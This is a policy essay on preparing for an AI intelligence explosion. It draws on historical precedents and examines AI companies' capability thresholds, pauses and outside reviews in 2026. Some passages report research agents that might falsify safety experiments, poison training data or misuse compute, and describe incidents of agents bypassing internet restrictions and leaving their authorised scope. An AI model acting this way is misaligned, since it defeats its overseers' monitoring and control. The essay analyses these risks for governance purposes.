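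Some measures might make an explosion more likely. More electricity and data centres would help the US keep its lead, but they would also relieve the shortage of computing power that might otherwise slow automated research. Suppose preparing raises the chance of the fast future from 20% to 30%. The expected loss from preparing then rises from 12 to 15.5, still below the 20 from waiting. Preparing would be worse than waiting only if it raised the chance above 43%. The Institute for Progress could add that cheap power has benefits unrelated to AI, and that a country with a longer lead can afford to slow down.

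Export controls are more contentious. The think tank treats them as a way to gain time, while Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policies to keep AI in few hands create single points of failure. In a later essay, they call chip controls a modest intervention but doubt that these can keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for more than a few months. Controls might also make China less willing to cooperate, although the think tank expects them to give the US more bargaining power. Export controls may be a good policy, but they are not low-regret because their value depends on all these judgements.

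Committees may also favour low-regret measures because they are easy to agree on. The Institute for Progress argues that the public needs far more information about how companies are automating research, yet it wants companies to share most of this voluntarily, with legal duties only for information about managing risk. A voluntary request is a small burden whether AI progress is fast or slow, but a company that wants to keep a sudden acceleration secret can refuse it.

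But many of these measures are hard to carry out. Eight of the 23 recommendations call on Congress to act, and the public largely opposes having data centres nearby, which makes the proposed data-centre zones difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience is often harder than restriction, because many agencies and organisations have to cooperate and pay for it. A president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order, and the companies bear most of the cost, so on this view governments choose restriction because it is easy.

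Planners can guard against both temptations by estimating, for each measure, how much harm it would prevent in the fast future, when it would start to work, and what it would cost if the explosion never comes. A popular measure that would prevent almost nothing may still deserve funding for other reasons, but it shouldn't count as preparation for an explosion. If the remaining measures would prevent too little of the harm, the government has to consider stronger ones, and can limit their cost by deciding in advance what evidence it would need before bringing them into force.

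## What earlier planning for uncertain dangers shows

Officials and scientists have prepared for uncertain dangers before, sometimes without deciding what evidence would make them change course. Five cases, from a flu scare in 1976 to the current effort to replace the world's encryption, show how such plans succeed or go wrong, though none closely resembles an intelligence explosion.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

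In January 1976, flu spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, and one of them died. He and several others had a virus related to the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 was likely to have antibodies against it. By March, investigators had found signs of up to 500 infections at the camp, but no person-to-person spread elsewhere.

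The vaccine advisers of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, met on 10 March. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study for the US health department, found that most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. The advisers saw these estimates as personal judgements, not science, so nobody argued for a number at the meeting. CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility". When the health secretary asked for the probability, an official answered "unknown". That day, the secretary wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

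In five days, a modest chance of a pandemic had become a forecast of catastrophe. The secretary had also merged two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 virus. Even someone who gave each a 20% chance would have put the chance of a repeat of 1918 at only 4%.

Sencer's memo also combined two decisions, whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks because they had just finished making the next season's vaccine. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains that manufacturers would soon slaughter the roosters they needed to produce fertilised eggs, and could not restart for months. But that deadline applied only to making the vaccine. The government could have stored it and decided later whether to inject it. One adviser, Russell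 Alexander, asked what evidence would justify storing the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered.

CDC's staff had a serious argument against waiting. The vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, while the virus caused illness within days and could cross the country by plane. Neustadt and Fineberg would have stored the vaccine until there was a second outbreak of a stated size. Sceptical state officials told them they could have planned and completed vaccinations within two months of such an outbreak. That might have been fast enough if the virus had behaved as it did in 1918, when several months passed between the first American outbreak and the widespread ones, but it would have been too slow if the virus had reappeared in midwinter.

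Storing the vaccine would not have saved much money, since the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the estimated $134 million cost. The main benefit would have been avoiding the vaccine's side effects. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis. The early data suggested a risk of about 1 in 105,000 after vaccination, 11 times the usual rate, and a risk of death of about 1 in 2 million. For 40 million people, that means roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. These risks would have been small compared with those of a deadly pandemic, but no pandemic came, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December.

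Even the decisions about which flu to vaccinate against were tied together, because manufacturers had mixed the swine flu vaccine with one against Victoria flu, the strain that was actually circulating. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the new health secretary could not protect older people against it without also giving them the swine flu vaccine.

Sencer and Millar, who had helped run the programme, still defended it 30 years later. They argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that the money was trivial compared with the cost of a pandemic. But they also thought the decision to start vaccinating deserved serious debate, and that the president's personal involvement had made the programme harder to stop. Neustadt and Fineberg count CDC's loss of credibility among the programme's harms, because people might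 ignore its next warning.

Flu differs most from AI in the remedy available. Flu experts knew how to make a vaccine and could test it within months. Governments have no comparable product to store in case of an intelligence explosion, although they can prepare inspectors and draft rules and emergency plans without putting them into effect.

### The 2009 pandemic and its dormant contracts

By 2009, many governments had signed advance purchase agreements so they could prepare for a flu pandemic without buying vaccine straight away. The agreements reserved manufacturing capacity and could stay inactive until an agreed event, such as an official declaration by the World Health Organization (WHO). In *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic*, Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi (2022) count 16 European Union countries with such agreements. They report that the first manufacturers could supply vaccine about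 three months after WHO declared an international emergency.

The weak point was the event that activated the contracts, WHO's declaration of a full pandemic. WHO declared one for a new H1N1 flu on 11 June 2009. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that whether an outbreak counted as a pandemic depended on how far the virus had spread, not on how lethal it was. *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza*, from the EU's disease agency, ECDC, notes that WHO's six alert phases did not track clinical severity either. As a result, contracts that governments had signed with a devastating virus in mind took effect for one that was mild in most patients.

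France ordered 94 million doses, partly because it expected each person to need two. It vaccinated fewer than six million people and cancelled 50 million of the doses. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE 2010) denounced a "waste of large sums of public money" and accused WHO of vastly overrating the danger.

That criticism was partly hindsight. Laboratories confirmed about 18,000 deaths, but *PIPDeploy*, a study of pandemic exercises, cites a later estimate of 284,000 in the first 12 months, more than 15 times as many. If experts could be that far off, a contract that depended on an early measure of severity might have started much too late. A better contract could have started production based on spread and used evidence of severity to decide how many doses each government had to buy.

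Thornton and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which buyers pay for an option instead of committing to buy. Suppose a government wants 50 million doses at €10 each. A firm order costs €500 million whatever happens. If an option costs €2 a dose, the government pays €100 million upfront and another €500 million only if it needs the vaccine. The option is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the doses is below 80%. However, manufacturers may be less willing to build a factory for a customer who might not buy.

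The contracts also moved part of the danger to other countries. According to *Transparency in Negotiation of European Union With Big Pharma on COVID-19 Vaccines*, wealthier governments with provisional contracts took almost all the vaccine companies could make. An AI plan could have a similar effect if one country reserved scarce inspectors, secure computers or defensive tools that others needed.

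A measure of how fast AI research is advancing, like a measure of how far a virus has spread, does not show how much harm will follow. Doctors could learn how severe the flu was from the first few thousand patients, but the first clear harm from an AI system might be impossible to reverse. An AI trigger therefore has to rely on abilities or security failures that make serious harm possible, rather than on the harm itself.

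### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers understood the fault and knew when it would matter, but not how many important systems it would disrupt. Edward Yardeni, an economist at Deutsche Bank, was among the most alarmed. His *Year 2000 Recession?* (Yardeni, 1998) told readers to "Prepare for the worst", and he later put the chance of a global recession at 70%. The U.S. Department of Commerce expected no lasting effect on the country's total output. Ten months before 2000 began, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) wrote that it could not predict what would happen because the data did not exist.

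Americans spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee's final report, describes hundreds of failures, including late Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies and reduced service from a spy satellite. Engineers fixed most of them quickly, and none caused serious disruption. The committee concluded that the effort had been justified, though it had spent almost two years urging people to prepare.

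Forecasts of failures in embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and lifts, were far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips to fail, or 20,000 to 30,000 in every million. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%, or about ten in every million. Testing a large random sample earlier might have saved much of the money that organisations spent hunting for faulty chips.

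Countries that started preparing late also had little disruption, which the committee found "somewhat surprising". The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that this made much of the spending look wasteful. The committee offered other explanations: some countries depended less on computers than people had assumed, many made repairs in the last two months using methods others had already worked out, and their emergency plans worked better than expected.

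The fixed date makes this case unusually easy. Every organisation had the same deadline and a direct interest in repairing its own systems. AI companies have no such deadline, and much of the damage from an accident could fall on people outside the company that caused it.

### Judging a precaution after nothing happened

A quiet outcome can mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was never serious. Suppose an analyst in 1999 thought there was a 50% chance that the Y2K bug was a serious danger. A well-prepared country would have had, say, a 90% chance of a quiet new year if the danger was serious and a 100% chance if it wasn't. If that country then reported no trouble, the analyst's probability that the danger had been serious should fall only from 50% to 47%.

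A country that had repaired very little provides much better evidence. If a serious danger would have left it a 30% chance of a quiet new year, a report that it had one lowers the probability that the danger was serious to 23%. These figures are invented, but they show why Quiggin's comparison matters more than the smooth transition in the US. The quiet new year would be much weaker evidence if the country had secretly made its repairs in December or had few computers to repair.

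The swine flu case is easier to judge. The vaccination programme can't explain why there was no pandemic, because the virus had disappeared months before anyone received the vaccine, and about 170 million Americans were never vaccinated. But this doesn't settle whether the decision was reasonable in March, when advisers' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ran as high as 20%.

Public reports can also understate how much went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to an international monitoring website, although reliable news services had described incidents there. Companies had little reason to admit to faults they had already fixed. AI companies may similarly have little reason to disclose an accident they narrowly avoided.

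Planners can make it easier to judge later whether a safeguard worked by recording, before they introduce it, what they expect to happen with and without it. They can also introduce the safeguard at different times in different places and compare the results, or count the attacks and errors it stops. Without such evidence, supporters of a restriction on AI research could credit it for the absence of an intelligence explosion, while opponents could say none was coming.

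### Recombinant DNA and rules that loosened

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), a historical study, describes the fear that cancer-causing or drug-resistance genes might cross between species and escape from a laboratory. Scientists had almost no data for estimating how likely this was.

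In 1974, a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to develop safety guidelines. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out what they agreed. The riskiest experiments would remain on hold, and the others could go ahead with precautions that depended on their risk. These precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

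The participants wanted the rules to be strictest at first and to change as knowledge grew. NIH issued its guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them two years later. The evidence for relaxing them included experiments in which researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself. By the early 1980s, NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments from the guidelines.

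The direct burden was modest. Some experiments paused for about seven months, and researchers then faced several years of extra equipment and paperwork. No known epidemic resulted from the research, but that alone doesn't show whether the rules prevented one. NIH then relaxed the rules in stages, each of which tested whether the stricter rule had been necessary. Harm still did not appear, even as the number of experiments grew rapidly.

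The historian Susan Wright gives a less favorable account in *Molecular Politics* (1994). She argues that scientists' lobbying and competition for a new industry did much to weaken the controls, and that the evidence of safety was narrower than its supporters claimed. Both accounts can be partly right. When officials can loosen rules, an industry can press them to do it, so it helps to decide in advance which experiments would justify a change and who will judge the results.

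Berg's committee could get scientists to pause their experiments because the field was small and relied heavily on public money. The scientists gave up a few months of work, and most expected their colleagues to do the same. A leading AI company that paused would risk billions of dollars in revenue and might fall behind a rival. The biologists could also study a suspect organism in a sealed laboratory, while AI companies already use the systems that raise concern for much of their daily research.

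### Post-quantum cryptography and Mosca's inequality

Much of the encryption that protects internet traffic relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. Nobody knew when such a machine would exist. In 2015, the cryptographer Michele Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that one would break RSA-2048, a widely used code, by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031.

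In 2016, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to propose new codes that a quantum computer should not be able to break, and other researchers spent years trying to break the proposals. NIST issued its first three standards in August 2024, even though no existing machine could break the codes already in use. The White House estimated that moving federal systems to the new codes would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035.

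Mosca explained the urgency with a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to move to new codes, and z the number of years until a capable machine exists. There is a problem if

x + y > z

Suppose a health service must keep its records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to replace its codes, and expects a machine that can break its current codes to arrive in 15 years. The first two periods add up to 18 years, so the service is already three years late. Even if it starts today, it will still be sending records under the old codes in year 8, and those records must stay secret until year 18. An attacker can copy them when they are sent, store them, and read them when the machine arrives in year 15.

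The latest safe starting date is z − x − y years from now. The table keeps the migration at 8 years and varies when the machine arrives. The last column applies to uses such as logging in, where a code only has to be secure when someone uses it.

| Capable machine arrives in | Latest start if data must stay secret for 10 years | Latest start if nothing must stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8 years ago | In 2 years |
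| 15 years | 3 years ago | In 7 years |
| 20 years | In 2 years | In 12 years |
| 25 years | In 7 years | In 17 years |

The health service needs to ask how likely it is that a capable machine will exist within 18 years, and whether it can accept that chance of exposing its records. It doesn't need to know the exact date. Even a low probability could justify starting early, because the service cannot make a stolen copy secret again.

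Starting early also gave researchers time to find mistakes. In 2022, two mathematicians used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, one of the codes that NIST was still considering, in about an hour. It had survived years of review. Because NIST was examining several kinds of code, the failure did not stop the programme. A government that had rushed to install SIKE everywhere would have made its systems less secure.

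For most AI measures, such as the inspection system in the earlier example, nothing corresponds to x, so the test is whether the lead time is longer than the time until the danger arrives. Security for AI models is an exception, because a thief who steals a model today can keep using it after the company improves its defences, much as an attacker can keep encrypted data.

Cryptographers know how the attack would work, so they can test a defence against it on paper, but AI researchers do not agree on how an intelligence explosion would unfold or which safeguards would still work during one. Better codes also leave most users no worse off, while a limit on AI research takes something valuable from the people who must obey it.

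### Separating preparation from commitment

In each case, planners could take some steps that kept their choices open and others that were expensive or hard to undo. They got into trouble when they did not decide what would lead them to move from the first kind to the second.

| Case | Step that keeps choices open | Larger commitment | What could connect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | Make and store vaccine | Vaccinate the whole country | A second outbreak of a stated size |
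| H1N1 flu, 2009 | Reserve factory capacity | Buy tens of millions of doses | Spread, then evidence of severity |
| Year 2000 problem | List and test systems | Repair or replace them | Measured failure rates |
| Recombinant DNA | Pause the riskiest work | Keep strict rules for years | Results of safety experiments |
| Post-quantum codes | Write standards and find old codes | Replace them everywhere | Dates worked out from lead times |

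Delaying the larger commitment makes sense only if planners can carry it out faster than the danger develops. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, a government that waited for the pace of AI progress to double would have about eight months before the pace reached ten times its starting level. The government would have to start earlier on any measure that takes longer, as the cryptographers did.

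Loosening restrictions works best when keeping a rule takes as much effort as ending it. If an AI restriction expires after a year unless officials renew it, officials who want to keep it have to produce current evidence of the danger. But automatic expiry could be reckless if the restriction is the only thing preventing an irreversible accident. In that case, officials could keep the rule until specified tests succeed, as NIH did for some experiments, and publish the tests in advance so that companies know what they have to show.

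### Choosing cases without choosing the conclusion

A bad analogy with the 1918 pandemic helped cause the trouble in 1976. Many officials had family stories about that pandemic, and these influenced them more than the evidence from Fort Dix did. *Thinking in Time* (1986), which Neustadt later wrote with the historian Ernest May, advises officials to list the differences between a past case and the present one, as well as the similarities, before drawing a lesson.

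The choice of cases affects the conclusions as much as the comparison does. In all five cases here, people took a warning seriously and acted on it, and the worst outcome has not happened. Someone who studied only these could conclude that experts exaggerate. But years before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, engineers had warned that the levees around the city might fail. Studying only ignored warnings like that one would suggest that governments should always do more.

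Advance purchase agreements can be used to argue for or against early action. An opponent could cite the Zika virus. Thornton and colleagues describe how UNICEF, the UN children's agency, committed to buying about 1.2 million Zika tests, but no major new outbreak followed. A supporter could cite the COVID-19 pandemic, when some rich countries had ordered about five vaccine doses per person by August 2020, before regulators had licensed any vaccine. They bought too much, but the danger was real and they needed at least one vaccine to work.

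A planning team can reduce this bias by choosing cases for features it can describe without knowing the outcome, such as a long lead time, disagreement among experts or irreversible harm. It should then look for warnings that people acted on and warnings that they ignored, including cases of each where the danger arrived and where it didn't. The search will still miss many ignored warnings that came to nothing, because hardly anyone writes about them. Even a careful set of cases therefore can't show how often warnings come true. It can suggest how a plan might fail, but it gives no reason to raise or lower the probability of an intelligence explosion.

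## Setting triggers inside AI companies

AI companies will usually see research accelerate before any government does, and they can respond within hours. Several have written down what they will do if their models reach certain abilities. Holden Karnofsky described these promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

An if-then commitment combines a capability threshold, a test that shows whether a model has reached it, and an action the company must then take. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it won't release the model until safeguards reliably block such requests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set such thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

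Safeguards take time to build, so companies often add an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level. Passing it does not normally stop a release. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Google released it. The warning time shrinks as progress speeds up. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required tests at least every three months. If progress became twice as fast, a model would gain as much ability between tests as it previously gained in six months, so the company would have to test every six weeks to get the same warning.

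Holding back a release does little to reduce the danger from automated AI research, because that danger can arise when a company uses the system internally. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents doing a company's research might falsify safety experiments, plant harmful training data, or use the company's computers for unapproved projects. Someone who stole such a system could also build more powerful ones without hiring expert researchers. The action a company promises to take when a trigger is met therefore has to include security, internal monitoring or a halt to development.

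### The thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's current threshold took effect in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) paraphrases it as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

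The table compares this with thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) and Amazon's framework (February 2025). Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was planning a revision, so the wording of its thresholds may have changed (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

| Developer and level | Threshold | Measure | Required response |
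|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Observed or expected pace | Stronger security and internal monitoring |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher gains the equivalent of "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Comparison with researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI research | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
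| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use leads to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | No figure | Security against criminal groups and insiders |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI | Must cost about the same as the team | Security against most state-backed attacks |
| Amazon | AI can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models | Company evaluation | No deployment without adequate safeguards |

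Of these thresholds, only OpenAI's Critical level explicitly requires a halt to development. Most of the others call for better protection while research continues, though many people assume that a company must stop when it crosses its own threshold. Continuing may be reasonable when the threshold is meant as an early warning, but a planner who is counting on a pause needs to check whether any company has promised one.

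Thresholds based on pace also respond late. If OpenAI waited for three months of evidence that it was advancing at five times its 2024 speed, it would make 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate during the wait. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but someone would have to decide what counts as superhuman. Even the High level is open to dispute, because OpenAI's "automated research intern" sounds similar to an assistant for every researcher but might be well below a mid-career engineer.

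Clymer and colleagues propose that AI agents have automated most of a company's internal research if giving them up would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. This threshold is easy to understand, but no company will run the experiment, so managers would have to estimate whether they had reached it.

Clymer and colleagues' higher threshold is for AI agents that could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. The agents would need to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By the time this threshold is reached, the researchers want companies to be able to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing their AI software and to tell their governments promptly about new dangers. They call both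 thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", because most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

### What happened to Anthropic's threshold in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The previous version included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The company also committed to publishing roadmaps for its safety work and risk reports that explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why.

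In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed that argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR found faults in the staff survey and found that Anthropic had overlooked the danger from a large acceleration of research before full automation. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also found that most of the tests of autonomous work had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to tell them apart.

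METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of public reports, after the model's release, that it had automated a key field of research. A lack of public reports is not evidence about models that only Anthropic's staff can use, and those models are the most likely to cross a research threshold first.

Anthropic then changed the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the "Updated threshold for automation of AI R&D". The new threshold focuses on the pace of progress. This fits METR's criticism better than a test for full automation would, because the pace can double while people still do important parts of the work.

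rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the 186-page document, found that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. The company's claim that AI had not yet doubled its research speed was a comparison with working without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, Anthropic published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 5.5. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card's estimate of the speed-up was at least 1.5-fold.

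METR returned to the question on 5 November, with much more access to the company's data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL reported that METR also judged that the public risk report understated the acceleration at the time.

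The two findings are compatible, because a model should cross an early-warning threshold before it is likely to cause a catastrophe. The timing is more worrying, because models that existed by mid-July may already have exceeded Anthropic's revised threshold, which took effect that month. If so, the threshold provided no advance warning, and Anthropic needed to have the promised security and monitoring ready almost immediately.

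In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company had already met it. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy. By 30 November, Anthropic did not appear to have published that analysis or declared that it had met the threshold.

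### Whether companies stop

OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended important work at least twice in 2026. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and the Press Trust of India reported another in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, announced a delay to the company's next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

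| Company and date | What set it off | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A security incident in July involving its agents | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy; its largest planned run also stayed on hold | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | OpenAI's decision |
| Anthropic, summer | Followed security incidents during evaluations | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic's decision |
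| OpenAI, September | A security incident during a training run | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | No end date announced | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | A decision to require better security and alignment, with no incident behind it | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress |

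The Press Trust of India linked the September pause to an incident on 20 September, but the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed government websites. Soon afterwards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

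The companies gave up training time in the middle of a close race, so competition does not make pausing impossible. But none of the four stops followed the crossing of a threshold for automated research. Three came after security incidents, and a new safety standard prompted the other. These cases provide little evidence about whether a company would stop because a forecast or a research measurement required it, before anything had gone wrong.

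The closest test of a written trigger concerned cyberattacks. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter controls. It confirmed the level on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, with the model's most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The threshold changed how OpenAI handled the model and who could use its full abilities, but less than four weeks passed between the warning and the start of the release.

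If Anthropic is advancing at about twice its earlier pace, as METR found, its November delay of six weeks may set it back as much as a 12-week delay would have at the old pace. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. RogerDearnaley, commenting on that post, notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

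Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical because outsiders never saw the original training date, cannot watch the new run begin, and have to accept Anthropic's judgement that its safeguards are ready. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October filing. Meanwhile, it kept releasing new models, including two in November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence about the cost of the delay, since index funds had to buy the stock that day.

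However, the filing makes it more likely that the delay is real because, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Outsiders can be fairly confident that Anthropic postponed something, but they don't know how much progress it gave up or whether it would have needed the time anyway.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, but safety and security research are exempt. The rule applies at the right point in the feedback loop, but Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and more capable.

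### How triggers fail

#### Vague measures

A numerical threshold can still be vague, because when a company acts depends largely on how confident it must be that the threshold has been crossed. METR's estimate of a doubling in pace, for example, came with a range of 1.3 to 3. Suppose Anthropic treats that as an 80% range and future estimates are equally uncertain. If it must be 90% sure that the pace has doubled before it acts, it will wait until the central estimate reaches about 3.1, whereas it will act at about 1.3 if a 10% chance is enough.

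Whether Anthropic has met the threshold also depends on how much of the speedup must come from AI. If the total pace must double, with AI as a plausible main cause, Anthropic may have met it. If AI alone must double the pace, METR's figures suggest Anthropic probably had not, because they imply that AI's contribution was about 1.7-fold. Anthropic's August statement compared its research with what it would be without AI, while the threshold, in Cotra's paraphrase, compares total progress with an earlier period. Both statements can therefore be accurate and still leave readers unsure whether the company has met its threshold.

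People can also confuse individual productivity with overall progress, but a company would reach a threshold of doubled productivity much earlier than one of doubled progress. Cotra assumes that AI research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so labour must become four times as productive to double the rate at which researchers find better algorithms. Overall progress also depends on training compute, so she estimates that doubling it would have required labour to become four to nine times as productive at first, and perhaps ten times now that the easier improvements are gone.

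Google DeepMind made its measure less precise. Its February 2025 framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration, but the September version refers only to historical rates. The earlier example might have become a poor guide, but without a replacement, outsiders can't tell how much acceleration would count as substantial.

#### Tests that saturate

Tests of dangerous abilities are most informative while models fail them. If a model can't complete a short research project, it probably can't run a research department. But once models pass nearly every task, the results no longer show how close they are to the dangerous level. The company can then build harder tests, which takes time, or rely on staff surveys and expert judgement. Anthropic used a survey in February, and METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

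Test saturation is easier to anticipate than many other failures. If scores rise from 40% to 70% in six months, the test may be useful for only another six months. The company should have a replacement ready before then, and should decide in advance what to assume if it doesn't, so that losing the test doesn't become a reason to continue.

#### Thresholds that move when companies approach them

Anthropic promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025 without having published the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth level. Anthropic replied that the original policy was outdated and that its current one defined capability thresholds for the fourth level.

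A company can revise a rule without trying to escape an obligation, and the July 2026 threshold was probably a better measure of the danger than one based only on full automation. But a company can also discover good reasons to change a rule just when the rule becomes burdensome. Applying both the old and new rules to its current models and publishing the results would make such changes easier to judge. If the new rule removes an obligation that already applies, the company could meet the old obligation first or ask someone independent to approve the exception.

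#### Judgement by an interested party

The person who announces that a threshold has been crossed may work for the company that would lose money by stopping. McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also its responsible scaling officer. His knowledge of the company makes him well suited to interpret the evidence, but his large stake in the result is a reason for someone else to check his judgement.

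Outside reviewers also worked under limits. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. For the November review of automated research, METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

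Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help set and oversee thresholds, because the risks fall on people outside the companies. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but outsiders would need the companies' internal evidence to make good decisions.

#### Competitors who have made no such promise

A trigger inside one company does not restrain the others. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, did not make the Seoul commitments. Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for automated research. If a careful company stops and a less careful one overtakes it, the world could end up with fast progress and weaker safeguards.

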